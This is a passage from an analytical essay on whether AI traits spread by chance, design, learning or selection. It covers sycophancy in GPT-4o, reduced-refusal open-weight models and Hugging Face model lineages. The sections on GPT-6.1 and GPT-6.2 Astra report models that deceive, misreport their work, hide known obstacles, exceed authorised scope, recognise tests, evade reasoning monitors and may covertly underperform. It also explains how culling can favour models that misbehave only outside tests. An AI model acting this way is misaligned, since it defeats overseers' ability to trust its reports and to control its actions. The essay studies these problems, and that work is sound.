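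A researcher can build this into the baseline by estimating how copying depends on past popularity across many models, ignoring the trait, and simulating with that rule. She could also shuffle the trait at random among the original models and count how often the shuffled trait spreads as well as flattery did. If flattery made the model popular in the first place, though, a baseline that takes its popularity as given will correct too much, because it will treat some real selection as chance. It is therefore best to start the simulation at the models' release, before any of them has a following.

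**Platform rankings.** Suppose 1,000 models leave 1,000 successors in each generation, and a download site features ten models chosen at random, which produce half of the successors. Each featured model leaves 50 successors, while the others average about 0.5 each. The variance in the number of successors is about 25, which reduces Ne from 1,000 to about 40. In the flattery example, the standard deviation from drift would be 14 points instead of 3.

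If the same ten models stay on the front page for several generations, their traits keep becoming more common, which looks even more like selection. The baseline should therefore reproduce what the site displayed and for how long. If a site occasionally randomised its rankings, researchers could directly measure how much copying a high position causes.

**Large developers.** Suppose ten platforms each have a million users and choose one assistant for all of them. Two platforms start with a flattering assistant, and five generations later five have one. A researcher who treats the ten million users as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 0.03 points and conclude that the 30-point rise could not be luck. But the platforms made only ten choices in each generation, so Ne is at most 10 and the standard deviation is at least 26 points. If some platforms imitate others, Ne is even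 lower.

The researcher can fix this by counting independent decisions. When one decision moves a million users, the simulation should move them together. She can still weight the trait by users when she reports how many people encounter it.

**Mutation bias.** The frequency increment test assumes that, without selection, a trait is equally likely to become more or less common. This assumption fails if copying itself changes the trait in one direction, which may be why accuracy rose among the prompts that Pilgrim and colleagues copied at random. If fine-tuning makes 9% of blunt models' successors flattering in each generation, and never makes flattering models' successors blunt, the share of flattering models will rise from 20% to 50% in five generations, even in an infinite population with no selection.

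A researcher can measure this bias by picking models at random, including unpopular ones, having people fine-tune them in the usual way, and comparing each model with its fine-tuned version. The simulation should then apply the average change found in these comparisons at every copying step.

Researchers can partly check the whole baseline by measuring traits that nobody is likely to care about. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) extends the frequency increment test by using other, independent parts of the genome to correct for changes in population size. For AI models, the reference traits might be small habits of punctuation. If these fluctuate as widely as flattery does, the fluctuation in flattery is weak evidence of selection. But AI models usually pass on all their traits together, so a researcher would need reference traits that are spread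 across the lineages differently from flattery and from one another.

### A procedure for testing against chance

A test that takes these problems into account could go as follows:

1. Choose the trait, the unit, the weighting and the time bins before looking at the trend. Someone who picks flattery because it has visibly risen has already selected an unusual case. Among twenty independent neutral traits, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level.
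2. Count the independent copying decisions and estimate Ne from how unequally the models leave successors. Where that isn't possible, use reference traits.
3. Measure the innovation rate and mutation bias by comparing parents with their copies.
4. Estimate how popularity and rankings affect copying, without using the trait.
5. Simulate at least 1,000 neutral histories from the real starting point, then sample and bin them exactly like the real data. The proportion with a change at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.
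6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable bins and values of Ne, and report all the results.
7. Add selection of a known strength to the simulation and check how often the test detects it.

The last step matters most when the test does not reject drift. *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series* reports substantial power in many situations when Ne times the selection coefficient is above 10. A rise from 20% to 50% in five generations implies a coefficient of about 0.28, so Ne would have to be above 36. With ten model lines, the product is only 2.8. Failing to reject drift among frontier models would therefore be almost no evidence against selection, even quite strong selection.

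If the test rejects drift, blind copying like that in the baseline would rarely have produced the change. The probability that chance was the cause also depends on how plausible the alternatives were beforehand, so rejecting drift does not by itself make that probability low. Flattery could also have risen as a correlated response to selection on something else, so the test does not show that flattery itself was the reason for the copying.

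Rejecting drift does not rule out a deliberate decision either. Guerrero Montero and colleagues' selection coefficient combines every systematic influence on a word's frequency. When they applied their method to Spanish words, it dated 18th- and 19th-century spelling reforms with good accuracy by detecting changes in the strength of selection. Those changes happened because people had decided how the words should be spelled. If several AI companies ordered their developers to make assistants less flattering, the resulting fall in flattery could also register as selection.

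## Ruling out developers' intentions and users' demand

Developers often leave dated records of their decisions to change an AI model. A researcher can use these records to check whether the developer intended a particular change.

### An intention audit

The researcher starts the audit by asking each archived version of the model the same questions to find which two versions the change falls between. She also notes what else changed at that point, since an assistant's behaviour depends on its system prompt and its memory of the user as well as its weights.

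She then collects what the developer said before that date about what it wanted. Useful documents include model specifications (published descriptions of how a company's models should behave), system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) and release notes. Post-mortems often give the best account of what happened in training, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because a company that had wanted an embarrassing change would have reason to deny it afterwards.

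Next, she looks for a deliberate intervention, such as a new reward or dataset. An intervention clearly supports the design explanation only if developers meant it to produce the trait. They may instead have aimed it at something else, and either foreseen the trait and tolerated it or not foreseen it at all.

Finally, she checks whether the developer could reverse the change, and how quickly. Fast removal shows that people controlled which version was in use, as in the breeder scenario, but not that the change was an accident, since companies also reverse changes they made on purpose.

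### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the main source for what went wrong.

After its initial training, GPT-4o went through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

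A new signal can favor flattery without anyone asking for it. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the new one, user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

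Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test (a comparison in which different users get different versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

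OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

We know the date of the change to within a day. OpenAI made the change deliberately, but says it was meant to make better use of feedback. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company quickly reversed the change. OpenAI's intentions therefore explain the new reward and the decision to launch, but probably not the flattery itself.

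Learning best explains how the model became flattering, because the trait appeared while OpenAI was training it. The details of that account could still be wrong, since OpenAI offered it as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Training the same model again without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would directly test whether that feedback amplified it.

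Users' demand and selection can both help explain the launch. Users gave higher ratings to answers they liked and favoured the new version in the A/B test, although rating a pleasant reply highly is not the same as asking for an assistant that flatters. OpenAI had two variants and kept the one users preferred. If they preferred it because it flattered them, OpenAI unknowingly carried out one round of selection for flattery. OpenAI selected against flattery four days later.

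### When attachment keeps a model in service

Removing the older GPT-4o was harder than removing the April update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed its warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company would watch usage when deciding how long to keep older models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users could not choose it, so the figure understates its popularity among subscribers.

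A rule that keeps whichever models people use is a selection criterion. If GPT-4o's warmth made people attached to it, and their attachment kept it in service for six more months, then its warmth helped it last. That counts as selection even though nobody copied the model.

User demand explains the episode at least as well, though, because users said openly what they wanted. Some also said they needed more time to move creative work to another model, which would be a reason to keep any familiar tool, whether or not its tone was warm. The protests also don't show that people wanted the extreme flattery of April 2025, since OpenAI had already removed that version.

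Keeping a model also has no lasting effect on the population unless something inherits its traits. OpenAI said that the feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, the warmth outlived the model, but it did so because developers listened to customers and put it into the next models. In the Price equation this would count as transmission, at least if the units are models. (Some users also tried to carry a favourite persona over to other models, which is a separate route of inheritance.)

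The case for selection rests on one popular model. It would be stronger if OpenAI had kept several equally old models available for different lengths of time, and the flattering ones had lasted longer even though their users said they would prefer candour.

### What people choose and what they would choose on reflection

The thumbs-up button records what somebody thinks a few seconds after reading a reply. In its first statement about the April update, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. To find out whether users really want flattery, a researcher would need at least three measurements.

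The first test is a blind comparison. People see two unlabeled answers to their own question, one flattering and one candid, and choose between them. The answers should contain the same information and be about equally long, or the researcher may measure a preference for longer answers.

The second is an informed choice, in which people who know how the two assistants differ decide which to use for the next month. Few people would sign up for a "flattering" assistant, but many might choose a "supportive" one, so the researcher should try both descriptions. Having to use the assistant they choose makes people less likely to give the answer they think they ought to give.

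The third measurement compares retention with stated satisfaction. The researcher randomly assigns each user an assistant, counts how many people are still using each assistant after a month, and asks whether they are glad they spent the time on it.

| Blind choice | Informed choice | Better retention | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Flattering | Flattering | Users want flattery, and demand is a sufficient explanation |
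| Flattering | Candid | Flattering | Flattery retains users who would reject it if they knew |
| Candid | Candid | Flattering | People return out of habit or dependence, against their own judgement |
| Flattering | Candid | No difference | Flattery pleases people briefly, and spreads only if companies follow ratings |

For example, suppose 1,000 people get each assistant, and after a month 62% are still using the flattering one and 55% the candid one. That gap is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 35% choose the flattering assistant once they know the difference, a company that keeps whichever assistant retains more users will be selecting for something most of its users don't want, whereas if 80% choose it, the company is giving most of them what they want.

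*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

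*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, using four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable ones made their views more extreme. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

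The last result is a problem for the demand explanation. If people mistake agreement for impartiality, they may think they are choosing a fair adviser, and might choose differently if they knew their mistake. But neither study settles this. People who say they would use a model again may not still be customers a month later, and people who prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that argues with them are partly showing that they dislike arguing. The second row of the table seems to me the most likely to be true of many users, but establishing it would require both the informed choice and the retention figures from the same people.

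Users also differ in what they want, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Even if users prefer candour on average, a large minority could knowingly want flattery, and for them demand would be the right explanation.

### GPT-6.1 Astra as a breeder's cull

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could become attached to it. The company had planned to release the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street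 Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not name them.

OpenAI had publicly presented staying within scope as a goal, so it is hard to argue that it wanted the opposite. But it did want persistence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain's statement that the new model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle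 is a missing permission. If so, training for persistence also made the model more likely to exceed its scope, and learning explains the fault without any competition between models.

Selection came afterwards, when OpenAI decided not to release the model, much as a breeder might refuse to breed from a dog that bites. OpenAI knew which trait it was rejecting, had a test for it, and could enforce the decision.

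This cull affects later generations only if GPT-6.1 Astra also leaves no descendants. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If OpenAI made that model by training GPT-6.1 further, the rejected variant left a descendant, and any improvement came from retraining. If OpenAI started again from GPT-6, the cull ended GPT-6.1's lineage.

Either way, the fault did not entirely disappear. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to this, titled "Blocker Deception". So honest reporting got worse in one respect between two released models, even though OpenAI had shelved the model between them partly for dishonest reporting. Shelving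 one model may be too little selection to offset the effects of training.

### Selection for passing tests

A developer who discards models based on test results can select only for what the tests detect. Heylighen describes a similar arrangement in animals, which have evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A pre-release test likewise rejects a model before it can fail in use. But an animal may still eat a poisonous berry that tastes sweet. Heylighen also discusses Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target.

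Suppose a company starts with three kinds of candidate model. Reliable ones and ones that misbehave only outside tests each pass 95% of the time, while openly unreliable ones pass 20% of the time. After each cull, the company builds new candidates that exactly resemble the survivors. The shares (which are invented) would change like this:

| Kind of model | At the start | After one cull | After three culls |
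|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 84% | 93% |
| Openly unreliable | 36% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Unreliable only outside tests | 4% | 6% | 6% |

The culls cut unreliable models from 40% of the total to under 7%. Models that misbehave only outside tests don't become more common relative to the reliable ones, but their share of the unreliable models rises from a tenth to more than nine-tenths. The company's tests therefore become nearly useless for finding the problems that remain.

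Such models would need some further advantage to displace the reliable ones. For example, reliable models might sometimes fail to finish a test because they stop to ask permission. If they pass 90% of the time and the hidden kind passes 99%, the ratio of hidden to reliable models rises by 10% with each cull, and the hidden kind catches up after about 28 culls. That would take more than nine years at three releases a year, but far less if a company culls dozens of candidates between releases. Training a model directly against the test could produce the same behaviour even faster, but that would be learning rather than selection.

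The dog breeders in Boudry's comparison had an advantage over AI developers because they lived with their animals and saw how they behaved on ordinary days. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its use has happened.

Some evidence suggests that current tests don't measure what people hope they measure. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated attacks on software supply chains, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack, according to Mint.

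The tasks were different, so both results could be correct. But a breeder would keep Astra based on the first test and Sol based on the second.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. According to passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch a model covertly underperforming.

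None of this shows that culling caused the change. More capable models may be better at recognising tests because they are better at recognising most things. A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently. A researcher would need several kinds of evidence to show that developers are selecting for good test behaviour.

One method is to score both the released and the discarded candidates on a new test that nobody used to choose between them. If the released candidates do much better on the test used to choose them but no better on the new one, the company has been selecting for test performance.

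She could also give models the same task with and without signs that it is artificial, such as placeholder names or an implausibly convenient password. If a model behaves well only when these signs are present, its good behaviour depends on being in a test.

Researchers can also check test results against ordinary use. OpenAI has run GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, which should resemble real work more closely than a purpose-built trap. If test scores improve over several releases while the rate of violations in real work stays the same, the tests are becoming less useful.

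These three would show that models behave better in tests than outside them, but training could have caused that too. To separate selection from training, she would have to measure every candidate's test awareness before the cull. If all the candidates become equally aware during training, learning explains it. If the candidates that pass are more aware than those that fail, the cull is favouring awareness. OpenAI already has one useful comparison it could publish, which is how often GPT-6.1 Astra and the models released before and after it recognised that they were in a test.

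## Open-weight models as a natural laboratory

AI companies seldom publish anything about the models they discard, but on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, failed models usually stay online alongside successful ones. Each model's page lists its upload date, its download count and sometimes the model it came from. Anyone can upload, so thousands of people independently modify the same few parent models. The site is the closest thing AI has to a fossil record, with the advantage that researchers can still run the extinct models.

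*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies conditions much like Lewontin's to whole trained models and their lineages. Fine-tuned models clearly inherit enough from their parents to meet the inheritance condition. Researchers still need to test whether lineages that succeed in deployment are more likely to be copied, and which traits bring that success.

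### Family trees and family resemblance

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on the site, linking each one to any parent its publisher had declared. One tree, which starts from an IBM model, has 147 members in five generations. The deepest lineages have nearly 40 generations.

Most lineages are much shallower. The data contain 191,072 links between a parent and a model fine-tuned from it, but only 40,922 fine-tuned models also have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 have a recorded great-grandparent. There are plenty of links for comparing siblings, but too few generations to follow a trait through the dozens that a small advantage needs to spread.

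To measure how alike two models were, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, short tags that give details such as licence, language and task. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave rare terms more weight than common ones, and calculated how closely the weighted counts matched, on a scale from 0 (no terms in common) to 1. They found the same general pattern with two other measures, and when they applied all three to the models' documentation pages, known as model cards. They compared only fine-tuned models, leaving out merges, compressed copies and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model).

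Laufer and colleagues liken metadata to DNA, but metadata only describe a model. Two models with identical tags may behave quite differently, and a publisher can change the licence tag without changing the weights.

Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. This would not be expected if children changed at random, because siblings are two rounds of change apart, while a parent and child are only one round apart.

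Suppose 15% of children change a tag, all to the same new value. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time, but two siblings match only 74.5% of the time. If 60% make the change, a child matches its parent 40% of the time and two siblings match 52% of the time. So siblings can match each other more often than they match their parent only on tags that more than half of the parent's children change, and mostly in the same way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are frequent and directed.

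Some of this resemblance may come from how Hugging Face tags models. When a publisher declares a model's parent, the model gets a tag with the parent's name, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. If the comparison included that tag, it made siblings look more alike. Large families also dominate the result, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while a parent with two children contributes one.

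### Changes in licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues then looked at how particular traits change from parent to child. They call a tendency to change in one direction a "drift", which is confusing here because "drift" can also mean change by chance, which is nearly the opposite.

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child | How common or consistent it is |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From companies' own licences, such as those for Llama and Gemma, towards permissive and copyleft ones | 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering of licences |
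| Languages | From many languages to one or a few, usually including English | Over 75% of models that list any language list English |
| Documentation | Model cards lose about 5,000 characters, roughly half their length | About 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated" |
| Task | From basic processing of text and speech, through translation and text generation, towards classification and reinforcement learning | 23% of children have a different task, and 95% of the changes fit a single ordering |

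Each ordering is the sequence that agrees with the most observed changes. For the 20 most common licences, the best sequence matches the more frequent direction of change in 132 of 140 pairs.

These findings all describe changes from parent to child, which belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. They could all occur even if every model left the same number of descendants, so none of them shows selection. Shorter documentation is probably mutation bias, since fine-tuning software often writes the model card. The shorter lists of languages seem to result from thousands of modifiers making the same decision. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text will list only English, even if the model can still use the other languages.

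Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' preference for openness explain the trends. These are reasonable hypotheses about why people who modify models make the changes, but they do not imply that the changed models then do better.

Selection could be favouring restrictive licences, even though the people who modify models push the average towards permissive ones by relabelling them. The model with the most children in the data is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator whose licence restricts commercial use. Llama and Gemma models also have restrictive licences and many derivatives. If models like these leave the most descendants because they are good, restrictive licences will have a positive covariance with fitness. Laufer and colleagues have published their dataset, so a researcher could calculate both this covariance and the effect of relabelling.

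### Licence changes that break the parent's terms

Licence changes are useful for testing whether a trait can spread against developers' wishes, because developers put those wishes in writing. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. Yet when a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

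Not every change is a breach. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists three sequences that count as conflicts:

- a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use
- a licence that forbids derivatives followed by any different licence
- a share-alike licence, which requires derivatives to keep the same terms, followed by a licence of another type.

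It treats a move from a permissive licence to a strong copyleft one only as a sign of risk, because it is still unclear how the law applies these software licences to AI models.

Licence restrictions also disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every link had a known licence, permissive terms survived from one end to the other in 95.1% of cases, while each category of licence that imposes obligations survived in less than 7%.

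The study does not establish that this large difference is one of fitness, because it measured only whether a label passes down a chain. Every chain in it had already reached an application, so it cannot show whether restrictive models reach fewer applications. The 95.1% does not show faithful copying either. Programmers give most of their software permissive licences anyway, and 77.9% of the steps from a model with a specialised machine-learning licence to an application also ended in a permissive one. Jewitt and colleagues think that developers who cannot satisfy a licence's terms probably fall back on a permissive label or drop the licence.

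Permissive labels have spread against the wishes of many original developers, which is good evidence that those developers do not control what happens to their models' descendants. But other people chose the new labels, so design can still explain the spread, and it is poor evidence of selection.

Selection would require relabelled models to leave more descendants because of the label. That is quite plausible, since a company that avoids non-commercial models might unknowingly build on a mislabelled copy of one. A researcher could test this by dividing all the children of one non-commercial parent into those that kept the licence and those that dropped it, then counting each group's descendants a year later.

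### Missing parents

All of this depends on publishers naming the right parent, and many don't. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) analysed over 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 36% had no model card, and about 35% of the remaining cards had no useful information about the model's origin, so roughly 60% of all models were undocumented. Even the informative cards often named only the base model at the root of the family. After checking 500 cards by hand, Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than half named the immediate parent. That would mean only about one model in five had a documented parent.

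Crediting only the original base model, rather than the immediate parent, distorts measurements of fitness. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama, nine other people build on the result, and all nine credit Llama. The records will show ten children for Llama and none for the model the nine people built on. Family trees will also look wider and shallower than they are.

The gaps are unlikely to be random, either. A publisher who has broken the parent's licence has a reason not to name the parent.

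A model's weights are also evidence of its ancestry, because fine-tuning usually leaves a child's weights close to its parent's. In a test tree of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the distance separating two models' weights and the number of steps between them in the tree.

Distance does not show which of two models came first, but kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights are far from the rest, can help. Kurtosis rose during general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning, so if two related models are both fine-tuned, the one with higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then looks for the family tree with the smallest total distance between linked models, with a penalty for links that contradict the order suggested by kurtosis.

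The method placed between 83% and 100% of links correctly in four collections of 105 image models. It also got all but one link right among five public versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. However, it requires advance knowledge of whether each model had general or specialised training, and Horwitz and colleagues tested it on far less than the whole site.

*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on other image models and got much worse results. The results were measured by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the true links and most of the links it reports are true. The score was 0.82 when each model was a later stage of training than the one before. It fell to 0.09 or less when siblings differed in small ways, such as the random seed or the learning rate.

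Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout, but that means very little because only 120 of the nearly 17,000 possible links among the 130 models are true. A method that reported no links would score over 99%.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests a newer method on language models, including descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For now, comparing weights seems most useful for checking the declared parents of a few hundred models in a single study. Reconstructing the whole record is much harder, especially because many siblings on the site probably differ only slightly.

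### Who supplies the parents

The population of base models is also changing. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Until late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI made up 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the last year of the data, those from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads, those from American developers 15.8%, and those from unaffiliated users 33.8%.

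Longpre and colleagues also describe new intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. One of them, the LM Studio community, accounted for 16.4% of the downloads of those newer models.

Download rankings can change depending on who gets credit for each download. When someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba), the credit can go to whoever compressed it or to Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and credit the original developer in some analyses. In a study of inherited traits, crediting the base model makes sense if it already had the trait, but would hide the trait's success if an intermediary added it.

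If people choose Qwen models for their capability and convenient sizes, any behavior those models share may also spread as a correlated response.

### Testing one trait: reduced refusal

Developers train most open-weight language models to refuse certain requests, and other people publish versions that refuse less. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such versions among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. The rate of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original.

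We cannot tell from these numbers whether refusing less helps a model spread. The whole site was growing at the same time. Output also jumped from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after November 2025, when new software made the modification much easier. That is a higher mutation rate rather than selection. The figure of 2.4 copies has no baseline, because 10a Labs did not count how many copies people make of ordinary models. It also depends heavily on a few people's habits, since three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

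**Comparing siblings.** To test for selection, a researcher could choose 200 parent models and collect all the children of each one that were published within the same few months, whatever became of them afterwards. She would give all the models the same requests and count how many each one refused. She could not rely on a model's name for this, because according to 10a Labs, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that modified models of this kind complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. She would also test general ability, in case the modification changed that too.

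A year after each model's publication, a researcher would count the models that other people had built from it. She would count compressed copies separately, because one account made 2,905 of them with a largely automatic process.

The comparison has to be between siblings because people may prefer to modify parents that are already popular. In this invented example, reduced refusal makes no difference at all:

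| Parent | Reduced-refusal children | Ordinary children | Average descendants of each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| Little used | 10 | 90 | 0.5 |

A researcher who ignored which parent each model came from would find that reduced-refusal models leave 2.5 descendants on average and ordinary ones leave 1.5, even though both kinds leave the same number within each family.

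The origin of these models has changed in a similar way. 10a Labs reports that Chinese base models supplied 1% of new reduced-refusal repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. It attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability, since several of the most prolific modifiers still work mainly with Western models.

**Size, date, publisher and promotion.** Siblings can differ in many other ways that affect copying. The researcher could fit a model such as

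$$\text{expected descendants} = e^{\,a + b r + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

where $a$ is a separate constant for each parent, $r$ is how many percentage points fewer requests the child refuses than its parent, and the $x$ terms are the things she wants to hold constant. If $b$ were 0.01, a model that refuses 30 points fewer requests would leave about 1.35 times as many descendants as an otherwise similar sibling.

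Size matters because more people can run a small model. Date matters because the largest families in Laufer and colleagues' data grew quickly and then levelled off, so a child that arrives late has fewer chances to attract followers. The publisher can also make a large difference. Laufer and colleagues found that models whose publishers had registered a permanent identifier (a DOI) had 29 times as many downloads as others, perhaps because people trusted them more or because they were already popular. To control for the publisher, the researcher could use the number of descendants left by the publisher's earlier models, or compare only siblings from the same publisher.

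Promotion is harder to deal with because, like popularity in a neutral model, it can result from the trait. A well-known account might compress a model because the model refuses fewer requests. The researcher should therefore report results with and without holding compressed copies constant, and record who promoted each model and the reason they gave.

**Shared ancestry.** A single reduced-refusal model might become popular for its prose and end up with 200 descendants, most of which also refuse less. A researcher who counts this as 200 successes instead of one will be far too confident. Related models also resemble one another in many ways besides the trait being studied. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 models in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* and found that including family relationships when predicting test scores raised the correlation between predicted and real scores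 by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

The simplest correction is to count each independent origin of the trait once. In each family, the researcher finds the model in which refusals first fell, pairs it with its most similar ordinary sibling, and records which left more descendants. If the trait makes no difference, the reduced-refusal model should have more descendants in about half the pairs. If it had more in 30 out of 40 pairs, that would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the expected 20.

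A researcher should also check her controls, as in a test against chance, by repeating the analysis with an irrelevant trait, such as whether the model's name has an even number of letters.

If models that refuse less are copied more, demand could explain it, since many people openly want such models. The researcher could check this by looking at what their descendants are used for. If the advantage appears only in uses where refusals get in the way, demand is a good explanation. If it is just as large among translation tools, people are probably choosing these models for some other quality, and reduced refusal is a correlated response.

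Ease of installation may be one such quality. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use reduced-refusal models, and 30% of them rely on a single family. 10a Labs attributes that family's lead mainly to its listing in the registry of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which lets users install it with one command. The growth in new applications also began in mid-2025, before the jump in the supply of models. But all of these applications use reduced-refusal models, so the data can show why people pick one such model over another but not whether people prefer such models to ordinary ones.

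An experiment would be more convincing, but a researcher should not publish new models of this kind to see how far they spread. She could instead publish matched versions that differ in how often they refuse harmless requests.

### Ways the test can fail

Downloads are the easiest measure of fitness to get, but a poor one. Longpre and colleagues point out that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M for its automatic tests, though hardly anyone uses that model. To reduce such overcounting, they count at most one download per user per day, and in many of their analyses they ignore downloads of models more than a year old. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

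Most of what happens after a model is downloaded cannot be observed. The radio station WYSU (2026) reports that open-weight models run on users' own computers, even without the internet, so their developers cannot monitor them. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 model services that were reachable from the public internet. Counting such services could measure use directly, but it would miss private installations. Counting later models built from the original avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out everyone who uses a model without building on it. A trait that appeals to users but not to people who modify models would therefore appear to have no advantage.

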